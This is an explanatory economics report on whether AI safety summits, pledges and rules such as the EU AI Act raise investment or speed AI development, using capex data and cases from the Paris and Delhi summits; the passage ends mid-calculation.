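# Do AI Safety Summits and Governance Announcements Spur Investment and Speed Up the AI Race?

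## The question, the events and how effects are measured

A governance announcement is a public statement of a rule, pledge, restriction or call for restraint on artificial intelligence, whether or not it is binding. Governments have made many since November 2023, when Britain hosted the first in a series of international AI summits. Companies have added voluntary commitments and, in 2026, public calls to slow down. These announcements are usually meant to make AI safer, but they might also draw investment into AI or push developers to move faster. They might instead reduce investment, slow development or have no detectable effect.

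Two groups of companies matter most here. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Hyperscalers, such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, are very large cloud companies that build and run data centres. They record their spending on chips, data centres and power supply as capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets. Alphabet belongs to both groups because it owns Google DeepMind.

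A capability race is competition in which developers or states speed up AI development because they fear a rival will build more capable systems first. Fast progress alone does not prove there is a race, because developers would also hurry if customers paid well for better models.

### Two links

The question has two parts. The first is whether summits and governance announcements lead investors, companies or governments to invest more in AI than they would have otherwise. The second is whether they speed up AI development, either through that extra investment or directly.

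A summit could increase investment without speeding up the AI race. A data centre built because of a summit may run search, video recommendations or chatbots for existing customers, which would not make the next frontier model arrive sooner. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and spending, finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to the top frontier developers, although their share may grow a good deal within a few years. Hardware can also arrive late even when the money is available. The technology commentator Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft lowered its expected spending for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late with capacity. More willing investors would do little to help a company in that position.

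The pace of AI development can also change without a change in investment. A developer can release a model earlier, shorten its safety tests or move staff between projects without changing its budget. It might do so because it learned from a rival's pledge how far along the rival was, or because a restriction will start in six months. A rule that delays the release of a finished model slows the public timetable but may not change construction plans.

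Several terms describe how announcements and rules can affect investment and the pace of development. Policy uncertainty is investors' and firms' doubt about which rules will apply to them. An announcement that settles the doubt can free them to invest, even if the rule itself costs money, while a vague announcement can add to the doubt and hold investment back. An anticipation effect is a change in behaviour after a measure is announced but before it takes effect, as when a buyer stocks up on chips ahead of an export ban. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity less dangerous. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, and AI developers may likewise develop faster. A common rule is a limit on the speed of development that binds every competitor at once. A developer that would never slow down alone might accept a common rule, so we can't infer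 much about such rules from evidence about one-sided pledges.

Share prices also need separate treatment, because they can move independently of spending. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all reported results in the last week of October 2026. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, a loss of $500 billion in market value, and Amazon's fell about 7%. Yet Alphabet kept its spending plan for the year at $195–205 billion, and Amazon kept its plan at about $220 billion. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% on the evening it gave its lower spending figure. These investors were reacting to earnings, not governance, but anyone who used the price moves to forecast construction would have been wrong about all three companies. The same caution applies to the moves in AI shares in September 2026, which followed public calls to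 slow down.

### The events

Most of the available evidence concerns these announcements:

- 7 October 2022: the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and later revises the controls several times.
- 1–2 November 2023: AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England.
- 21–22 May 2024: AI Seoul Summit, where AI companies sign voluntary safety commitments.
- 1 August 2024: the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, enters into force, with duties that start in stages.
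- 10–11 February 2025: AI Action Summit in Paris.
- 16–21 February 2026: AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- September 2026: leaders of large American AI developers publicly support slowing development.
- 29 September 2026: White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies sign with President Trump.
- 2027: planned AI summit in Geneva.

Investors may start adjusting to an event long before its official date. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and negotiators settled the main terms in December 2023, so investors had more than three years to adjust before the Act entered into force in August 2024. Other news around the same date can also affect investment. The timeline in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, includes two such events in the weeks before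 the Paris summit. On 21 January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to put between $100 billion and $500 billion into American data centres. Six days later an app from the Chinese developer DeepSeek reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Either event could explain a change in AI shares or spending plans in early 2025 that might otherwise be attributed to the summit.

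### Event studies

An event study is the standard way to find out whether news moved a share price. Researchers compare a share's return around an announcement with the return they would have expected without it. The difference is the abnormal return, the part of the share's return that the movement of the whole market does not explain:

abnormal return = R(i,t) − (α + β·R(market,t))

R(i,t) is the return of share i on day t, and R(market,t) is the return of a broad market index on the same day. Researchers estimate α and β from data before the event, typically several months of trading. β is how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. If a share has α = 0.05% and β = 1.3 and the market rises 1%, the share's expected return is 1.35%. If it actually rises 2%, its abnormal return is 0.65%.

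Researchers then add up the daily abnormal returns over a window, such as from the day before the announcement to the day after, to get the cumulative abnormal return. A wider window captures leaks and slow reactions, but also more unrelated news.

For AI companies, the unrelated news is often the release of a new model. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) sorted listed companies by how closely their share prices follow growth in the paid use of AI models. Over the five days around a release by a frontier developer, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%. When they also adjusted for well-known patterns in returns, such as those linked to company size and recent price momentum, the difference fell to 0.9%, with weaker statistical support. The definition of an "expected" return can therefore nearly halve an estimate.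 A summit held in the same week as a major release could also appear to lift AI shares when the release caused the rise.

The same data, which run from January 2024 to April 2026, can also mislead in a less obvious way. The most exposed companies beat the least exposed by about 0.6% in an average week, and still by 0.34% after the economists dropped the weeks with frontier releases. Even an event with no effect would therefore tend to fall in a mildly good week for AI shares. The term α removes this drift only if researchers estimate it from a period that resembles the event window.

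A single event also provides weak statistical evidence. If a share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 1.5% on ordinary days, the sum over three independent days has a standard deviation of 1.5% × √3, or about 2.6%, so only a move of roughly 5% can be distinguished from ordinary variation. Adding more companies helps less than expected, because the summit falls on the same day for all of them and their shares tend to move together.

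Other problems are particular to this industry. The largest AI companies make up a big part of the American market index, so subtracting the market's return also subtracts part of any effect on them. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares for most of the period since 2022, so researchers must infer effects from the share prices of their suppliers and backers. An event study measures only the effect of news that surprises investors, but summit dates are public months ahead, and much of what the host hopes to announce leaks early.

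Even when no other news distorts it, an abnormal return measures a change in expected profits rather than investment. A licensing rule that kept out new competitors could raise an established developer's share price while reducing total investment in AI.

### Difference-in-differences

To study spending itself, economists more often use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group exposed to a policy with the change in a group that was not:

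effect = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

The second bracket estimates how much the exposed group would have changed without the policy. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can observe this directly, so the best available check is whether the two groups followed similar trends for several years before the policy.

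The EU AI Act shows how badly the method can go wrong. Stanford HAI reports that private AI investment in 2025 rose 7.2% in Europe, to $20.9 billion, and 160.2% in the United States, to $285.9 billion. These figures imply increases of about $1.4 billion and $176 billion. Using Europe as the exposed group and the United States as the comparison would suggest that the law reduced European investment by about $175 billion in one year, more than eight times the total Europe attracted.

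That number is not credible, because the American increase came disproportionately from a few very large funding rounds, and nothing suggests that Europe was about to have similar ones. The Act also affects the comparison group, since American developers that sell in Europe must comply with it. A better design would compare firms in the same country and line of business that differ in how much of their work the law covers. Even then, an anticipation effect can distort the "before" figures. If firms cut back as soon as they hear of a law, a comparison that starts on the day it enters into force will miss the cut.

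### Additionality

Summits tend to produce lists of pledged investments. The additionality of a pledge is the part of the investment that would not have happened without the event where the company announced it. Measuring it requires knowing what the company would have built anyway, which the company has no reason to publish and may not know.

Some partial evidence shows whether a summit pledge is new investment. If the site, building permit or power contract is older than the summit, most of the project probably is too. Companies also publish spending plans, and a pledge that leaves the company-wide plan unchanged looks like a new label or location for money already in the budget. At Delhi, for instance, Microsoft said it was on track to invest $50 billion in lower-income countries by 2030, which suggests the plans were already under way.

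The answer also depends on whether investment is counted for one country or for the world. If a company builds a data centre in France instead of Spain, the investment is fully additional for France but adds nothing to the world's computing power. The French government may reasonably count that as a success, but it would change the speed of AI development only if the French site opened sooner or later than the Spanish one would have.

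A pledge's effect is harder to detect when the pledge is small relative to the company's total spending. If Microsoft pledged $10 billion over five years at a summit, that would be $2 billion a year, or about 1.2% of its planned capital expenditure for 2026. Late deliveries changed that same plan by $5 billion in a single quarter. Even if the whole pledge were money Microsoft would not otherwise have spent, the increase could be impossible to see in its accounts.

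### The baseline

Spending was already rising steeply, so any effect has to be distinguished from that trend. The table shows the annual capital expenditure of the largest hyperscalers, from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, alongside Stanford HAI's figures for private AI investment worldwide. The Stanford series covers private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million.

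| Year | Hyperscaler capital expenditure (Vanguard) | Private AI investment (Stanford HAI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | $159 billion | $113.0 billion |
| 2023 | $154 billion | $104.3 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion | $151.5 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $344.7 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion (full-year estimate) | no full-year figure yet |

The two columns should not be added together, because the same dollar can appear in both. A frontier developer raises money from investors and pays much of it to a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company builds data centres to supply it.

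Other counts of hyperscaler spending are similar. Fitzgerald's yearly tally for Platformonomics, *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, also puts 2025 spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $416 billion. By Fitzgerald's later count, these four spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* adds Oracle and uses the companies' regulatory filings, because each company defines capital expenditure differently when talking to investors. On that measure, spending has grown about 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend held.

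The hyperscalers are a sensible baseline because they own so much of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. But their spending figures include more than AI. Amazon's total covers warehouses and trucks, and its cloud division accounted for only 72% of it in 2025. The figures also miss some data centres. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes how hyperscalers increasingly let a separate company borrow the money and build a data centre, which they then rent on a long lease. This turns what would have been capital expenditure into a running cost. Meta's $27 billion data centre project in Louisiana is financed this way.

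Even reputable sources can disagree about how much a company spends. Stanford HAI puts Google's 2025 capital expenditure at more than $150 billion, while Platformonomics puts it at $91.5 billion. For a single company, its filings are a safer source.

In the United States, government spending on AI is small compared with private investment. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's report counts about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants over the twelve years to 2024, less than a tenth of American private investment in 2025 alone. In China, by contrast, state-run guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The private investment series excludes that money, so a large Chinese response to a foreign announcement could be missing from the table.

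### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Bletchley is the clearest case. Hyperscaler spending dipped in 2023, the summit took place that November, and spending rose by $87 billion, or 56%, in 2024. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the whole increase would count as an effect of the summit.

The more likely cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a year before the summit. Platformonomics notes that Amazon's cloud division and Meta cut their spending in the first year after that release, and that Google took more than a year to noticeably speed up its building. Data centres take a long time to plan and supply, so much of the money companies spend in the year after a summit follows from decisions they made before it.

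Growth of 70% a year is about 14% a quarter. Pick any date since 2023, compare the quarter before with the quarter after, and spending will usually have gone up by something like that. The Delhi summit fell in the first quarter of 2026, when spending rose from $140.6 billion to $156.1 billion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) supplies a better comparison, because the group had projected $155.1 billion for that quarter in February. Measured against the trend, the apparent effect of $15.5 billion shrinks to $1 billion, well within the error of any such projection. (It was also far too early for a pledge made in Delhi to have turned into concrete and chips, so this is weak evidence against an effect as well.)

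Subtracting a trend can hide a steady effect. If a series of summits, laws and warnings had been pushing spending up steadily since 2023, their influence would be part of the trend and would be subtracted with it. This possibility is hard to rule out with spending data alone, but the trend has strong causes that do not depend on governance. Revenue at the frontier developers has grown very fast, and Microsoft's finance chief was still telling analysts in October 2026 that demand exceeded supply.

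The spending trend may also change for reasons unrelated to these events. Epoch AI calculates that the five hyperscalers' cash spending on property and equipment has been growing about 70% a year and their cash from operations only about 23%, so spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. (The date shifts by a quarter or so depending on the starting point of the fit.) After that, the companies must draw on savings, borrow or issue shares to keep up the pace. The September 2026 calls to slow down and the White House Accord came at almost exactly that time. If spending growth weakens in 2027, the shortfall in operating cash will be a serious rival explanation to the calls and the Accord.

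National accounts give a wider view of investment. Klein, an economics writer, calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026) that American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, against a stable average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. The rise since the end of 2024 was especially fast. But Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, attribute part of the earlier increase in AI-related investment, from 2022 on, to new chip factories, which the CHIPS and Science Act encouraged with subsidies. Government action can therefore affect these totals when it includes funding, but this is not evidence about whether a declaration or a safety pledge does.

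### Measuring the pace of development

Spending and computing power are at best inputs to progress. Computing power has been growing faster than spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Because chips improve, a flat budget would still buy more computing power each year. Developers can also waste computing power or find ways to need less of it.

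The simplest measure of output is the time between model releases. It is easy to collect but can easily be misread. Companies decide which updates get a new version number, and releasing a small update under a new name shortens the interval. The release date also depends on when a company decides to sell a model. If a governance announcement leads a developer to hold back a finished model for more tests, the interval grows even though work on the successor continues privately.

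Benchmark trends are a more direct measure of what models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and researchers can plot the best score over time. Once models solve nearly every task, the curve flattens even if they keep improving. Developers can also train models to do well on a popular benchmark. Indices that combine many benchmarks reduce both problems, but their results depend on which benchmarks they include and how they weight them.

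Such an index can also show how close the competition is. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. In a capability race, this gap may matter as much as the leader's speed, since a developer with a rival four months behind has less room to pause. But the gap is a poor measure of speed, because it narrows both when followers accelerate and when the leader slows down.

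Independent evaluators sometimes have access to a company's internal data, as METR did when it estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had accelerated. Unlike release dates, such estimates cover work that the public has not seen. But they depend on what the company agrees to show the evaluator and let it publish, they come out irregularly, and each is based on a few models from one developer.

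None of these measures has a good comparison group, because every frontier developer hears of the same summit on the same day and watches how the others respond. Difference-in-differences can still work for a rule that affects only some developers, such as an export control. Researchers studying a declaration addressed to the whole industry mostly have to rely on timing and on what developers say or document about their reasons.

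## Investment pledges made at AI summits

At the Paris summit in February 2025, France announced €109 billion of AI investment in the country, and the European Commission announced €200 billion for the EU. The hosts of the two earlier summits had announced nothing close to these amounts. This change is the most visible evidence that summits bring money into AI, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the totals included and what the companies involved have done since.

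### Why companies announce investments at summits

A government that hosts a summit needs a public result. An investment announcement is easier to get than a joint declaration because it requires only a willing company. Declarations are slow to negotiate, and important countries may refuse to sign them.

President Emmanuel Macron had political reasons to want a large total of investment pledges. Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that he lost his parliamentary majority in 2024 and that his programme of tax cuts and labour reform then stalled. Promoting France as an AI hub became central to his economic message.

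Companies also gain from the arrangement. A data centre needs land, planning permission and a very large grid connection, and in France the state influences all three. *Follow the money* (Lahaye, 2026), an investigation for the French watchdog Observatoire des multinationales, reports that data centre operators have paid a reduced electricity tax since 2018 and that some have had faster grid connections since 2024. A law of April 2026 lets developers bypass certain planning and environmental rules. A company waiting for state decisions on a project has good reason to please the president, and it risks little by making a pledge because it can usually drop it without a penalty.

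Companies also know the date of a summit months ahead, so one that would otherwise have announced a site in January or April can delay the news or bring it forward. The finance news site BeBeez (2025) noted that companies had announced billions of euros for French AI before the Paris summit opened. According to the Tunisian business magazine Managers, the United Arab Emirates announced its campus in France on 6 February, and Macron gave the national total on 9 February, the eve of the summit. Announcements would cluster like this even if the summit had changed only their timing.

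### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain designed the Bletchley summit of November 2023 around the risks of the most capable models. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the hosts capped attendance at 100 people representing 30 countries. The main outcomes also concerned safety. Twenty-nine signatories agreed on a declaration about the risks of frontier AI, and Britain and the United States each announced a public institute to test advanced models.

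The British government said it would raise its budget for AI supercomputers for researchers from £100 million to £300 million. The new total was about a quarter of one per cent of what the hyperscalers spent that year. Britain had a separate event for private investment, the Global Investment Summit at Hampton Court Palace on 27 November, where the government announced pledges of £29.5 billion across the whole economy.

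The pattern was similar around the Seoul summit in May 2024. AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments there, and the leaders' declaration had 11 signatories, including the EU. Britain added £8.5 million in grants for safety research. The large AI investment that month was Microsoft's pledge to invest €4 billion in France, made eight days before the summit opened. Microsoft announced it at Choose France, an annual event at Versailles where the president courts foreign companies. AI governance was not on the agenda there.

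When safety summits and investment events were held separately, companies announced their pledges at the investment events. Bletchley and Seoul may have drawn investors' attention to AI in other ways, but they provide little evidence that talks on AI safety attract pledges directly.

### Paris

France merged the two kinds of event. It replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name, and CSIS lists innovation and investment among the main themes. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. In CSIS's view, this made agreement among governments much harder but helped France attract interest in its AI sector.

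The Paris summit achieved little on governance. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The signatories agreed to launch a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. Many companies that had signed the safety commitments in Seoul had kept them by then, but CSIS found that none presented its safety framework in Paris. They showed new products instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Days later, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.

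The €109 billion was private money. Macron compared it to Stargate, the American data centre plan announced three weeks earlier. The largest known part was the Emirati campus, at €30–50 billion. Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in London, pledged €10 billion for a supercomputing site.

The total pledged was small next to some estimates of what France would need. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), published as the summit opened, put Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 4%. It estimated that if Europe aimed for 16% by 2030, in line with its weight in the world economy, France's part would cost €200–250 billion. A need that large is another reason a French government might have sought these investments even without a summit.

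### The EU's €200 billion

Von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the European total of €200 billion in her speech to the summit. More than 60 European companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it through an existing private scheme, the AI Champions initiative. The Commission's programme, InvestAI, was to add the other €50 billion. Three quarters of the total was therefore a statement of intent by private firms.

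The private part is difficult to trace, but the public part is easier. InvestAI was meant to help pay for AI gigafactories, very large computing sites for training advanced models. The EU opened the tender for them on 30 July 2026, more than 17 months after the speech. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the call covers seven sites. The EU hopes to raise more than €10 billion in public money, including contributions from member states, and expects this to attract another €20 billion from private investors.

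News reports give different figures for the size of the programme. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) led with the €10 billion in public money. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, gave the full €30 billion but noted that only about €1 billion of it was committed. Andrei Stan (2026), in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*, reports that the Commission wants the sites running by the middle of 2028. If they open on time, this part of the Paris announcement will deliver its first new computing power more than three years after the summit.

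The gigafactories are less likely than many summit pledges to be relabelled private projects, because they are a public programme with its own budget line and tender. Some of this investment may well be additional, at least for Europe. But the Commission could have proposed the programme at any time in 2025, and the summit may have contributed little beyond publicity.

### Delhi

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 put still more emphasis on growth. It opened with an exhibition of more than 300 companies and organisations from 30 countries. Chief executives discussed investment with government leaders at a round table, and only one of the summit's seven working groups dealt mainly with safe and trusted AI. The summit ended with another non-binding declaration. India also set a world record for the most pledges to an AI responsibility campaign in a day, with 250,946.

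India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said infrastructure pledges exceeded $250 billion, about twice the French total in Paris. The largest came from the Indian conglomerates Reliance, which promised $110 billion over seven years, and Adani, which promised $100 billion by 2035. Spread evenly, the two pledges come to roughly $27 billion a year, or about 3.5% of what the hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026. The government planned to add more than 20,000 AI chips to the 38,000 it already offered to Indian users.

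Investment pledges with distant deadlines are hard to judge. A company that promises to invest $100 billion by 2035 can invest little for years without breaking its promise, and few people will check in 2035 whether it invested the full amount.

India also attracted large sums without a summit. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *Macron and Modi court tech CEOs in AI infrastructure race*, attributes a $48 billion commitment from Amazon to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's personal diplomacy. If that is right, a head of government's diplomacy may matter more than the summit, which is one of several occasions for it.

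### What became of the French pledges

The Paris summit is the best case for checking whether pledged investment was delivered, because nearly two years have passed and the French government has published figures. Lahaye cites an estimate by the newspaper *La Tribune* that the government had secured almost €90 billion of the €109 billion pledged within ten months.

But "secured" can mean much less than financed or built. In January 2026 the government invited the companies behind the pledges to a meeting in Paris. The French Ministry for AI and Digital Affairs' *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), the press release from that meeting, states that 13 developers had made announcements at the AI summit or at two Choose France events. More than three quarters of them had a site or were securing one. Across all the projects the ministry was following, companies sought 28.6 gigawatts of electrical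 power. Projects with both a site and a commitment to connect it to the grid accounted for only 5.8 gigawatts, about a fifth of the total.

The two sets of figures don't cover the same projects, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, a reader who knew only that 83% of the money was "secured" would not expect so much of the power to be missing still.

Fluidstack's project shows how quickly a pledge can fall through. In February 2025 it was a memorandum of understanding with the French government, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*. The company had "strong interest" from financial partners and expected the €10 billion first phase to run in 2026. In January 2026 the French ministry listed the proposed site, at Bosquel in northern France, among five with especially good prospects for a grid connection.

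Seven weeks later, Fluidstack withdrew from the Bosquel project. The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the withdrawal to larger contracts the company had won in the United States, including a $50 billion agreement to build data centres for Anthropic in New York and Texas. Fluidstack also left a second French project, linked to the AI developer Mistral. The authorities reopened Bosquel to other bidders.

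Fluidstack's summit pledge in France failed, but there is no sign that the world lost any computing power. The company moved its efforts to a place where a frontier developer, Anthropic, was ready to pay. The case illustrates the difference between national and global additionality. If Fluidstack had stayed, France would have gained a large site, and Anthropic might have found another builder or waited longer.

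The Emirati campus is still planned, but progress is slow. The site is in Fouju, a village of 650 people outside Paris, and the backers include the Emirati fund MGX, Mistral, Nvidia and the French state investment bank. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report from June 2026, puts the cost at €50 billion and the end of the first phase in 2028. At that time residents could still comment on the plans, which include 11 buildings and 613 backup generators, and about 100 people had held a protest picnic. By October opponents had filed five legal challenges, according to Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir* (2026), an anonymous opinion column hostile to the opponents.

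Pledges can also grow. Energy Connects reports that the planned capacity of the MGX project had doubled to 3 gigawatts by June 2026. Macron had personally negotiated the agreement with the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, and without this effort the campus would plausibly have gone to another country. The village's mayor, Jonathan Wochenmayer, defended the project by saying, "If the data centre weren't here, it would have been somewhere else."

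Given these dates, the Paris pledges can have had only a limited effect on the pace of AI development so far. Developers have trained no models in 2025 or 2026 at a campus whose first phase ends in 2028. Any effect on how fast frontier developers advance will mostly come later, and will depend on who rents the sites.

### The French total against one year of hyperscaler spending

A short calculation shows how large the French pledges are by the standards of the industry:

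additional spending per year = pledged total × additional share ÷ number of years

The pledges total €109 billion, or about $125 billion at the mid-2026 exchange rate. Accounts of the announcement describe the period only as "the next few years" or "the coming years", so the table uses three possible periods and compares the pledged spending under each with the $777 billion that Vanguard's figures give for hyperscaler capital expenditure in 2026. The last column assumes that half of the pledged money would not have been spent without the summit.

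| Period assumed | Pledged per year | Share of 2026 hyperscaler spending | Share if half is additional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | $42 billion | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| 5 years | $25 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 10 years | $12.5 billion | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Five years is a reasonable middle case for how long the pledged money will take to spend, since the first phase at Fouju alone runs to 2028. That works out to $25 billion a year. Hyperscaler spending is on course to rise by about $361 billion between 2025 and 2026, more than fourteen times as much. The hyperscalers will spend as much as the whole French total in about two months.

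The figure of half is only an illustration, and the true share could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly all. Fluidstack's withdrawal alone removes 9% of the total.

The percentages are only a measure of scale, because MGX and Fluidstack are not hyperscalers and their money would not appear in the hyperscaler totals. The same sums are very large for France. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counted $69 billion in data centre investment announced there in nine months, according to *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), a student report from EGE, a French school of economic intelligence. A summit could thus transform one country's data centre industry even if its pledges are a tiny share of the world's spending on AI.

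### A meeting without pledges

King Charles held a different kind of meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland on 17 September 2026, where he invited leaders of the AI industry to consider whether they could agree on shared principles for the technology. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private policy discussions, led further confidential talks, and the results came out on 4 December.

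Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports that there are ten Dumfries House Principles. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), they call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits to be shared fairly, and for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The organiser's announcement, Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), also calls for "prudence at the frontier" and states that the principles do not prescribe a regulatory system.

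The announcement includes no investment, although people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part. If meeting to discuss responsible AI were enough to prompt a pledge, companies like these could have made one.

The difference seems to be due to the host. A constitutional monarch cannot grant a building permit or cut an electricity tax, and he does not need to announce new jobs to win an election. OpenAI had paused a British data centre project in April, citing energy costs and regulation, which a statement of principles does not change. However, a single meeting is weak evidence, and the companies could take their business directly to the British government instead of raising it at a royal reception.

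### Do summits cause investment or collect it?

The case that summits cause investment rests mainly on the work governments do around them. A summit gives a president a reason to call foreign leaders and investors, and gives his officials a deadline. After the Paris summit, the French state identified 63 sites suitable for data centres, and by January 2026 developers had secured 26 of them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Bloomberg that Macron's summit "fundamentally changed the conversation in Europe". OpenAI has an interest in good relations with Macron, so Lehane's praise is weaker evidence than the list of sites. The summit will have had a real effect if data centres open on those sites years earlier than they would have without it.

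Companies may instead have already decided to invest and used the summit to announce it. French data centre capacity had grown by 21% in 2024, before the summit, and the lower electricity tax had been in place for seven years. A former member of an environmental commission that reviewed the project applications told Lahaye that most projects were for about 80 megawatts in 2020 and closer to 250 megawatts by 2025. France could offer nuclear power and a strong grid whether or not it hosted a summit.

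The pledges made at Choose France in June 2026 support this second reading. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) reports more than €110 billion for AI and data centres, slightly more than the whole Paris total. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, pledged most of it. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, reports that SoftBank plans to spend €45 billion on three sites in northern France by 2031 and might raise this to €75 billion. *Choose France 2026* (Nachez, 2026) gives a lower total of €93 billion for the event and counts only SoftBank's €45 billion as firm. The rest consists of conditional maximums and plans spread over several years.

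An ordinary investment event thus produced as much as an AI summit had, with no declaration on AI and no safety agenda. The 2025 AI summit may partly explain why SoftBank came in 2026, if it made France more credible, but that would be an effect of France promoting itself, which any large business event might have achieved, and not of governance talks.

The two readings could both be partly right. The available evidence best fits the view that summits influence where some companies build and when they announce it, while demand for computing power determines how much they build in total. The evidence so far does not support a firm estimate of the size of the summits' effect.

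Dated documents, such as land options and applications for grid connections, would be better evidence. Companies rarely publish these, but grid operators keep dated queues of applications, and a researcher with access to the French queue could check when every project in the €109 billion applied.

The timing of announcements could also help show whether summits create investment or only gather existing plans. If they only gather plans, announcements should be unusually rare in the weeks before and after a summit, and the yearly total should hardly change. If they create investment, announcements should peak at the summit without such a gap, and the yearly total should rise above that of similar countries that did not host one. A monthly breakdown of UNCTAD's count for France would be a first step in testing this. A comparison with countries that bid for the same projects and lost would show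 whether the investment France gained would otherwise have gone to other countries.

The strongest evidence that summit pledges increase global investment would be a hyperscaler raising its worldwide spending plan after a pledge and naming the new site as the reason.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates the following one in 2028. Researchers could record every large data centre project in both countries before the invitations go out, then check which of them are later announced as summit pledges.

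## How announced rules affect investment in AI companies

Unlike an investment pledge, a rule is mandatory, and companies may respond to it by spending less, spending more or moving the money elsewhere. Economists have looked for these responses in share prices, venture funding, startup creation and patents. Much of the evidence concerns the EU AI Act, because it covers many industries and the European Commission proposed it as early as April 2021.

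### Three ways a rule can affect investment

A company that expects new rules to be costly to follow may drop a product, and investors may pay less for its shares. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, for example, put heavy duties on "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that could affect people's safety or fundamental rights. According to Stanford HAI's *The European Commission’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), developers would have to assess these systems against the Act's requirements before release and monitor them afterwards.

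Opponents of the Act made forecasts on this basis. *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), from the American technology think tank ITIF, warned of significant costs for European businesses and consumers. ITIF's affiliate, the Center for Data Innovation, forecast that the Act would cut AI investment by 20%, and Tech Monitor reported that it stood by this number in the dispute that followed.

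Business groups made a similar claim about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the training of frontier models. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) cites a consultancy's conclusion that substantial parts of the state's AI-related industries would close or leave. The chamber opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it the following month, so nobody could check the forecast. Closing and leaving would also have had very different effects, since a developer that moved from San Francisco to Texas would have taken its money and models with it.

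Rules can also encourage investment by ending uncertainty. Suppose a company can spend €100 million on an AI product that will be worth €150 million if the coming rules are mild and €60 million if they are strict, and both are equally likely. If the company waits a year, it will know the rules and can then choose to invest only if they are mild. It discounts next year's money by 10%.

value of investing now = 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = €5 million

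value of waiting = 0.5 × (150 − 100) ÷ 1.1 = €22.7 million

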